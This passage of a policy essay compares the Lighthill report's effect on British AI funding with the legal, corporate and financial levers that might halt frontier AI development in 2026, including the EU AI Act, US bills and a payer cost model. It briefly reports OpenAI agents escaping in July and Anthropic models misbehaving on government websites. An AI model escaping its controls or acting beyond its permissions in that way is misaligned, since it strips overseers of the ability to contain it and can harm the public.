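Anthropic's operating costs were slightly higher than its revenue that quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million. Adding that to revenue gives operating costs of roughly $17.5 billion, or $70 billion over a full year at the same rate. UKRI's yearly AI funding is about 0.7 per cent of that annual figure. Anthropic has also made $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. UKRI's AI funding for all four years would cover about 0.2 per cent of those commitments.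 According to EconoTimes, the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

Even these shares overstate what UKRI could do, since it doesn't pay for Anthropic's training runs. If a new Lighthill report persuaded UKRI to cancel all of this funding, universities would lose posts and doctoral places, researchers would lose up to £250 million of extra cloud computing, and a Cambridge supercomputer would lose a £36 million upgrade, but frontier developers would lose almost nothing. The £1.6 billion excludes AI money elsewhere in UKRI's budget, but the conclusion would be the same even if the figure were three times as large.

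Such a cut could also backfire, because it would mainly hurt academics who can examine a company's claims without being on its payroll. They often depend on public grants, and UKRI's priorities include explainable and trustworthy AI. UKRI shows no sign of wanting to withdraw funding in alarm, and one stated aim of its strategy is to attract frontier laboratories to Britain.

### The European Union

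The European Union (EU) has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, roughly what UKRI plans to spend on AI over four years.

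The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

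The EU's AI Act gives a review like Lighthill's a more direct way to stop AI work than any other law does. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and require the company to give them access. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It may first talk to the company and accept binding promises instead.

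The Commission is not known to have ordered any company to withdraw a frontier model, and in early December 2026 its enforcement powers were only four months old.

The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act also cover less than the people calling for a slowdown want. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore has no clear power to stop a training run, or to stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which worries Amodei most. A company that withdrew a model from Europe would lose European customers but could keep training in California.

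### The White House and Congress

In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before companies released them widely. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) counted the plan among several that would effectively slow the industry, but noted that no formal agreement to pause existed. The executive branch would control the review, which would begin when a company wanted to release a model. But the right to inspect a model does not include the right to block its release, and the accord the companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

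President Trump's position makes his administration unlikely to block a model because AI is advancing too fast. He told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That view is consistent with blocking a model that helps people attack American computers, but it would be harder to reconcile with holding back a whole generation of models because their developers did not yet understand them.

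Presidents can also undo their predecessors' executive orders, so a statute would last longer. In an October 2023 order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Bills before Congress would create several ways to control AI development. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would ban deployment if a company refused testing, but a company that cooperated would comply even if the results were bad. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets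 in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

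The words "catastrophic" and "imminent" in the court test would each make a halt harder. "Catastrophic" rules out the incidents that have happened so far, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which did little damage. "Imminent" is a bigger obstacle for anyone relying on forecasts, because a judge could accept Amodei's September warning about a more capable swarm of agents and still find that a danger six months away was not imminent. The bill his company was circulating a month later might therefore have been useless against the disaster he described.

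A strict test has reasonable arguments in its favour. An official who can halt a company's main product on suspicion can also punish a company for its politics or favour its rivals, and a court makes that harder. A strict test might also survive a legal challenge that would defeat a vague one. But the draft put the whole burden of proof on the government, which knows much less about a model than the company does. Amodei's November proposal dropped the imminence requirement. If Congress adopts either version, its choice will largely determine whether a safety review can stop a model or only provide information to people suing to stop it.

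### State laws

The best-known American state laws on frontier AI require disclosure but leave the decision to release a model with the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within fifteen days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

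California and New York have each come close to creating a power to stop AI work, but their governors intervened. A California bill would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar restriction on release in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's disclosure law.

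### Chip controls and public contracts

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It has tightened and loosened the rules repeatedly, most recently in January 2026, when it opened the way for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The controls are based on an official judgement about national security, not on findings about any particular model. An American company needs no export licence to buy chips for an American data centre, so the controls slow foreign developers but not the leading American ones. The cap on computing power that Lifland favours would need a new law to cover domestic purchases.

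Public contracts seem most like the SRC's control over research funding, because a government that buys AI can stop buying it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million is now little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic.

The US government has used its position as a customer to put pressure on Anthropic, though to loosen the company's safeguards rather than tighten them. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Despite the dispute, its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September, by Nolan's figures. Losing a customer that accounts for so small a part of its sales can embarrass a company, but it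 can't curtail its research the way the SRC's funding cuts did at Edinburgh.

### China

Chinese regulators can already order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. The rules, in force since August 2023, require a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Hundreds of services have registered, so companies take the system seriously. But much of the system concerns what a model may say, including on politics, and there is no well-known case of regulators suspending a frontier model because people might lose control of it.

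The same rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. As in Europe, the rules mostly do not cover training or internal use. That may change, because China's planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. They would apply to deploying restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. Officials could use the controls to keep a dangerous model from spreading, but the controls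 would not stop anyone inside China from building one.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain no longer has the power that the SRC held by funding research, and no legal power has replaced it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It finished the report four weeks later, in about half the time Lighthill took to complete his.

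The seventh of the ten gaps the report lists is a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Most of the others help explain why that power would achieve little alone. An official who wanted to halt a model would need a definition of unacceptable risk, and British law has none. The official would also need access to the model, an independent check on the company's safety claims and prompt reports of incidents, and no company has to provide any of these. The committee also wants controls on training and on internal use before release. It asks for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases such as open-weight models, which nobody can recall because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

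The government's expertise is in the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 to test advanced models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and the paper says that relying on companies' goodwill has put its access under threat. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A power to order a stop matters most in that situation, because a company that agreed with the institute could stop by itself.

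The committee notes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Even with new powers, a British minister could not halt a training run in Texas. Parliament could still regulate what foreign companies sell in Britain, much as the EU does, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. An open-weight model from China would be harder to control, because British firms could keep running copies on their own machines after Britain banned its sale.

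A proposed amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency if they threatened lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment with the support of eleven MPs, and that the government had not endorsed it. The power would help if an attack were running on computers in Britain, but it would do little to slow frontier development, which mostly happens elsewhere.

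### The British government's response

The government came closest to responding to the committee on 30 November, when the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in Parliament. Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham reads out the letter's conclusion that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise it if it keeps developing as it is now, and that serious harm might follow. The institute also said that it remained highly uncertain.

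This official expert warning was addressed to the head of a government and formally had more authority than Lighthill's personal survey. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and had offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. No British law let him impose on them anything comparable to what the SRC did to Edinburgh.

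Burnham offered four principles instead. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve good purposes. Byrne said these echoed his committee's report, which is true of the principles on openness and independent checks. But the first principle leaves open which official could intervene and what would happen if a company refused. Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with the plan. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

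A British AI law will probably have to wait, because Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a law, although Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the summit.

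His government had already given a cautious reply to another committee. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them, and called for immediate action. The reply, published two days after *Guardrails for growth*, stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators. Meanwhile the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Britain is therefore paying for more warnings like the institute's, but it has not settled what a minister could do in response to one.

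Putting the international agreement first makes sense because, if the important companies are abroad, a purely British law would miss most of what worries the government. But the agreement then depends on the governments that have jurisdiction over them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China to join. Trump had rejected attempts to rein in superintelligence only hours before Burnham first made his case at the United Nations.

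### Boards, founders and trustees

Without a law, the people who can stop frontier work are mostly inside the companies. Under the structure described in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, public shareholders have almost no control. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly own its stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

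According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing their vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

In principle, the trustees could respond to a safety review more freely than any investor because they have no shares to protect. Through the board, they could replace a chief executive who ignored a warning. But no particular finding obliges them to act, and they are not known to have forced a halt. Amodei himself announced the delay to Anthropic's next models. An outside reviewer would therefore have to convince either the trustees or the founders, who built the company on the belief that they could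 develop dangerous technology more safely than others.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows that a board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive and still lose if the staff and a large investor side against it. The nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. The board had not acted on a safety review, and it lost support by explaining its decision poorly, so the case does not prove that a well-founded safety decision would fail.

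OpenAI later gave its safety and security committee a narrower power. When the company changed its structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require protective measures, up to halting a release. The company has paused training since then, but the committee is not known to have ordered those pauses. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has the final say over the lab, and Google's two founders hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

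### Whether investors could act as the SRC did

Investors, like the SRC, supply much of the money for the research they back, but their loss of confidence affects frontier AI companies less directly. A research council that declines to renew a grant leaves a laboratory with less money. Shareholders who lose faith in a company can sell their shares to someone else, which can lower the share price and make the next round of fundraising more expensive, but the company keeps the cash it raised when it first issued the shares.

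Anthropic also depends less on investors for its daily costs than a young technology company usually does. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs. That revenue came from customers, who are far too numerous to make a decision together as a committee can. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) emphasises the company's continuing net losses, but the $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and greatly exaggerates how much new money the company needs to stay open.

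Investors have more power over Anthropic's growth. Its $895.4 billion of commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the payments are not due for years and revenue is rising fast, but the company may well need to borrow or sell more shares to meet them. If lenders and shareholders all refused at once, it would have to build fewer data centres and probably train smaller models, which would be a full slowdown without an order from any official.

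The commitments also make a voluntary halt more expensive. A company that has promised to pay for computing capacity owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity for training, so a long pause would reduce its future income without reducing its bills by as much. The SRC had no comparable commitments when it stopped supporting work on a robot.

A few investors could apply more pressure than the rest. Amazon and Microsoft have large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Siegler points out, and they also sell computing capacity to AI companies. If they refused to sell more, they would come closer to the SRC's position than any ordinary shareholder could, because they would be withholding something the research needs. But they would lose sales and lower the value of their own shares, and their contracts may not let them refuse. The developer could also buy capacity from Google, another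 big seller, or build its own data centres. To get the result Lighthill got from one council with no money at stake in robots, a reviewer would have to persuade several rival companies to give up income together. Evidence of danger may not persuade them if it also seems to confirm how powerful the product is.

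## A finding of failure and a finding of danger

Lighthill told the SRC that one kind of AI research was not succeeding. The finding of a safety review of frontier AI would be that the research might succeed and do great harm. The SRC could act on Lighthill's finding out of self-interest, because a funder that stops paying for failing work keeps the money. A funder would have a self-interested reason to act on a finding of danger only if enough of the harm would fall on the funder itself.

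### A payer's calculation

A model with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a payer continues a project as long as the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost. With a prize of 100, a chance of 0.3 and a cost of 20, the net value is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the payer continues. If a reviewer convinces the payer that the chance is only 0.1, the net value falls to −10 and the payer stops.

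Suppose the reviewer instead leaves the chance of success at 0.3 but finds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing 10,000, which adds an expected harm of 200. To a payer that bears a share *s* of the harm, the project is worth 10 − 200*s*, which is negative only when *s* is more than 5 per cent. A payer that bears 1 per cent still expects to gain 8. If nobody else benefits from the project, everyone together expects to lose 190.

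A warning can make a project look more attractive, since an expert who calls a model dangerously capable also confirms that it works. If the warning raises the payer's estimated chance of success to 0.4, the net value before any harm doubles to 20, and the payer stops only if its share exceeds 10 per cent. A finding of failure instead makes any harm that depends on success look less likely, so a sceptic like Lighthill has little reason to ask about danger.

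In the model, the decision is all or nothing and the payer cares only about its own money. Real companies can slow down a little, and the people who run them may care about strangers. Still, the model helps show what a reviewer would have to change.

### Liability, insurance and regulation

Liability law raises the payer's share by making a developer compensate the people it harms. But however strict the law is, a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example has assets of 150, a 2 per cent chance of losing everything costs it 3 on average, or 1.5 per cent of the expected harm. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Liability therefore works better for moderate harms that a developer could afford to compensate than for the catastrophes that advocates of a slowdown worry about most.

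Compulsory insurance avoids part of this problem because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. If the law required cover for damage of up to 1,000, an insurer that accepted the 2 per cent estimate would have to charge at least 20, which is twice the project's net value, and the developer would stop. An insurer that put the chance at 0.2 per cent could charge 2, and the developer would carry on. The reviewer would then have to convince the insurer instead of the developer, and the insurer would need enough money to pay after a disaster.

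Regulators can also impose fines, which add to the expected cost, or make the prize depend on safety. Suppose a developer can sell a model only after it passes a safety test, and thinks it has an even chance of passing. The developer's chance of collecting the prize falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the net value falls to −5. Under that rule, a finding of danger affects the payer the same way as a finding of failure. An official with the power to stop the work could do so regardless of the payer's calculation.

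### When a rival continues

If Lighthill was right about robot building, the SRC lost nothing when American laboratories continued it, because they were wasting their own money. But a funder that stops because of danger has to worry that a rival might cause the same disaster anyway. The funder would then suffer along with the rest of the public, whether or not it had stopped. Stopping would spare it only the consequences that fall on whoever caused the harm, such as having to pay compensation.

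The rival might also take the payer's existing customers. If stopping would lose the payer business worth 15, while continuing would gain it 10, continuing is worth 25 more than stopping. The payer would then stop only if compensation exceeded 12.5 per cent of the expected harm, instead of 5 per cent.

A competitor's progress can also make a payer give up. If the competitor gets so far ahead that the payer's chance of success halves to 0.15, the net value falls to −5 and the payer quits without any finding of danger. The most advanced work then continues at the competitor.

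### The AI100 report

If the model is roughly right, evidence of poor returns should affect AI investment more than evidence of danger does. The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) offers something close to Lighthill's kind of finding. According to AI100, a Stanford project that examines the field every five years, its standing committee recruits a panel of researchers. A panel of twelve, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, wrote the third report, which came out on 10 November 2026.

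The panel credited the main advances of the past five years to scaling, or building AI with ever more computing power and data. It found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for frontier models costs too much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way".

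The panel did not think AI as a whole was failing. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways, including that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and science, and that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. The panel also warned of emerging dangers, especially in cybersecurity. Lighthill had offered the SRC no better way to do category B research, whereas a funder could read AI100 as advice to change methods and keep going. METR's finding that AI help nearly doubled the speed of improvement at Anthropic is compatible with this, because better algorithms can speed up progress even when more data and computing bring smaller gains than before.

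Two weeks earlier, the chief economist of Apollo Global, an American investment firm, had given a blunter verdict on returns. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes his conclusion that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The exception matters because technology companies pay for most frontier AI and earn money when other companies buy it, whether or not those buyers profit. But buyers who see no benefit will probably stop buying eventually, so the finding suggests that future profits from frontier AI may be smaller than expected.

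Some of the benefit also goes to people who pay little or nothing, so a technology can be very useful without giving its funders a good return. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it.

### Spending after the findings of failure

Just before the AI100 report came out, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Investors were already uneasy. After Alphabet released its quarterly results, a record fall in its shares wiped out almost $500 billion of its value, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект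 попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Alphabet still confirmed plans to spend up to $205 billion, and Amazon kept its plan to spend about $220 billion.

Twenty days after the AI100 report, the credit rating agency Moody's forecast that those four companies, together with Oracle and CoreWeave, would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 界面新闻's Chinese news report *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). The forecast covers two more companies than the October figures, so comparing the totals exaggerates the growth, but Moody's clearly did not expect the biggest spenders to cut back.

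Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence were gloomier about smaller companies. 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) reported on 7 December that they had cut their forecast for spending by "neoclouds" from 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The analysts cut their forecast for Microsoft by 11 per cent and for Amazon by only 2 per cent. Their main reasons were limits on infrastructure, worse financing conditions and growing worries about data-centre expansion.

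AI100 probably had little to do with either forecast. Companies plan data centres well in advance, so an expert report can't change many of those plans within a month. Even the SRC, which had commissioned Lighthill's report and controlled the money, took eleven months to end support for Freddy. But the uneven cuts resemble the British case. The forecasts fell furthest for companies that need outside money to expand, and hardly at all for Amazon, which can pay for its plans from its own large businesses.

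Moody's also expects the big companies to borrow more, which would give lenders more influence. A lender earns interest but doesn't share in the gains if a project succeeds spectacularly, so it has less reason than a shareholder to tolerate a low chance of success. Findings of failure may carry more weight as debt funds more of the expansion. Lenders would still care little about a safety warning unless it threatened repayment.

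Recent spending on AI counts against the idea that funders quickly obey warnings of failure. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of AI companies and their funding, counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. Large companies kept raising their spending through most of that period. Perhaps they did not believe the warnings, or they thought the technology was worth building even if shares were overpriced. They could also choose among dozens of opinions they had not requested, whereas the SRC had only one to consider and had asked for it.

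### Investment after warnings of danger

Investors do not seem to have withdrawn from AI after the warnings of danger in the summer and autumn of 2026. Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's advanced chips, reached its highest ever value on 6 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and more than three weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown. Customers kept buying too. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer, according to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly report. However, much of that growth must have come before the escape.

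Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing in history. Two months earlier, Amodei had warned about a swarm of agents, and six weeks earlier the company had disclosed how its own models behaved on government websites. Investors may have thought these risks remote, or too widely spread to hurt Anthropic in particular. Some may have trusted the company more for being open about them.

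AI shares fell heavily that autumn, but the explanations were mostly financial. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia had lost nearly half its value by 20 November and blames falling confidence, tighter credit, a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about whether AI spending could last. Possible export controls and votes against data centres made the fall worse. Bomey does not list safety warnings among the causes. The fall began five weeks before the AI100 report, so the report did not start it.

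Two events in early December fit the model especially well. On 4 December American technology shares fell after a news report about OpenAI's target for revenue growth, according to 金融界's *泡沫并未破裂，只是在慢慢泄气* (2026), a Chinese market report. Cryptocurrencies had meanwhile crashed because of worries about the security of the encryption they depend on. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, so AI research may well have contributed to the worries. If it did, a finding of danger moved a great deal of money, but the people who sold were those who expected to bear the harm, and the AI's developers lost much less from it.

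The evidence from 2025 is less useful. Stanford HAI recorded 362 AI incidents that year, up from 233 in 2024, while American investment in AI rose to $285.9 billion. More people were using AI, which would increase both numbers even if investors took every incident seriously. The 2026 evidence has gaps as well. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded when it reported its models' behaviour in October, so there was no share price to compare before and after. The rest of the market was reacting to interest rates and Nvidia's troubles then.

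The companies' decisions fit the model less well. OpenAI paused training after the July escape, and Anthropic delayed its next models without any law requiring it. Perhaps both companies expected to bear more of the harm than they do in the model, through lost trust or stricter regulation, or perhaps their leaders wanted to avoid hurting people. A company also loses much less from a short delay than from giving up the prize, so it could have reason to delay even if its share of the harm is too small to make it stop.

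### Customers, staff and public consent

People who expect safety reviews to work could object that a developer bears more of the harm than it pays in legal bills. Customers may leave after a frightening incident, and researchers may resign or refuse to train the next model. In the example, the payer breaks even when the chance of success is 0.2, so it would stop even with no liability if a warning drove away enough talented staff to cut the chance from 0.3 to below 0.2. More than 1,200 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, so the companies can't assume that everyone will keep working whatever a review finds. But no mass departure followed the July escape, and most signers were asking for government help, not threatening to leave.

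A lack of public consent is already hurting AI companies. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November elections. Two days after the vote, AI shares had one of their worst days of the year, with Nvidia losing 9.3 per cent and CoreWeave 9.8 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. But share prices had risen strongly the day before, when investors already knew much about the election, so the votes may explain only part of the fall.

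The votes were not necessarily about dangerous AI either. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and people can oppose one near their home without any opinion about superintelligence. But the Quinnipiac poll showed that nearly all Americans want safety guardrails of some kind. If a safety review turned that general wish into opposition to particular building projects, it could raise developers' costs even if it persuaded no investors that AI was dangerous.

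### What a government would count

Governments can also weigh harms that companies do not bear. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth, especially now that the companies warn of existential risk. On this view, the public bears far more of the harm than any shareholder.

Some officials have begun to estimate such costs. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in November that its staff were modelling three possible economic effects of AI. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026), these were a productivity boom, rising unemployment and a disappointing payoff that lowers share prices. Workers would bear most of the cost of unemployment, and an AI company has little financial reason to account for it in its plans.

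A government that counts all the harm should also count all the benefits, and might then decide to continue. Suppose success in the example would be worth 1,000 to the whole country, including better medicines and free services, although the company could collect only 100 of that. The net value would be 0.3 × 1,000 − 20 − 200 = 80, even after subtracting the full expected harm. On net value alone, the government would stop the project only if success were worth less than about 733 to the country. It might also stop at a higher value if it cared more about avoiding an irreversible disaster than about the average outcome, or if a delay could reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit.

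Stopping dangerous work would also be harder for ministers to defend than stopping unsuccessful work was for the SRC. The SRC could point to the money it had saved. If a government prevented a disaster, the public would see the lost jobs and delayed products but not the disaster, and the companies could say it would never have happened.

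## Who reviews, who chooses them and who believes them

A government that stopped AI work to prevent a disaster would be asking the public to trust its advisers. The SRC trusted Lighthill, an outsider. He turned out to be right about the largest question he considered but wrong about several smaller ones.

### Where Lighthill's authority came from

Lighthill told readers that he was a lay person in AI and had made only "such limited studies" as two months allowed. His authority came from his reputation in other sciences. He held the Cambridge chair once held by Isaac Newton, and he had no AI grant to win or lose. According to Lam, the British Establishment commonly asks an expert known for sound views to give a judgment on a public controversy. In his later rejoinder, Lam put Lighthill in the top quarter of such appointments and called him an "inside-outsider" because of his broad scientific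 background.

Lighthill also wrote alone, so he could call spending on speech recognition "wholly wasted" without needing anyone else to agree. A committee of AI researchers, engineers and biologists would probably have argued over category B and settled on milder wording. The man who chose Lighthill also ran the body that would act on his advice.

Lighthill left out a summary because he thought that a report of this kind could help only people who read all of it. This may have backfired. If Lam was right that most of the scientists the report influenced had never read it, they had no summary to correct the rumour that it was hostile to the whole field.

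Because Lighthill wrote alone, the report was forceful but harder to check. He mentioned Winograd's thesis, an article by Turing and an American review of machine translation, but gave readers almost nothing else to look up. In his reply in the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Michie asked whether Lighthill had followed the accepted practice of giving references that others could check, and Lighthill mostly had not. A co-author who had written a chess program would probably have caught the error about chess that McCarthy later found. The SRC's steer is another weakness. Even if Lighthill ignored it, a funder that picks a reviewer with well-known opinions about research has already influenced the verdict.

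Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, yet all five people Michie named (McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and Alan Robinson) are on the report's list of contributors. The complaint and the list can both be accurate, because Lighthill did not say who had helped him through published work and who through letters or conversation. McCarthy described the people on the list as authors whose works Lighthill had consulted, which fits Michie's account. Lighthill did thank people for answering his "many requests", so he must have asked somebody. Michie's complaint therefore means that some of the field's leaders had no chance to answer Lighthill before he reached his verdict, which is a serious fault, but not that he ignored American research.

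McCarthy recalled an exchange at the Royal Institution that might have helped the public judge Lighthill as a reviewer. McCarthy had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, one of the world's leading authorities on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored", and was disappointed that the BBC cut the exchange. He wrote this in a 1990 draft that gives the wrong year for the debate, and soon after the broadcast he had called the editing fair. If McCarthy remembered correctly, Lighthill held his own field to the same standard as AI, but that standard would have ended a good deal of worthwhile physics. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and, McCarthy wrote, made considerable advances.

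### How his forecasts turned out

Lam reviewed Lighthill's judgements in 1990 and found more of them right than wrong, though he admitted that it was hard to reach an overall verdict. He would have judged them less favourably a few years later, because computers passed three of the tests in the table below between June 1996 and June 1997, just before the end of the twenty-five years that Lighthill had tried to predict.

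| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | Date and event that settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should expect a highly general, self-organising system with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century | 31 December 2000: the century ended without one | Right |
| Recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | June 1996: American banks began using a neural network to read cheques | Wrong |
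| Chess programs play like county club members, and masters beat them easily | 11 May 1997: IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov | True in 1972, but a poor guide to the future |
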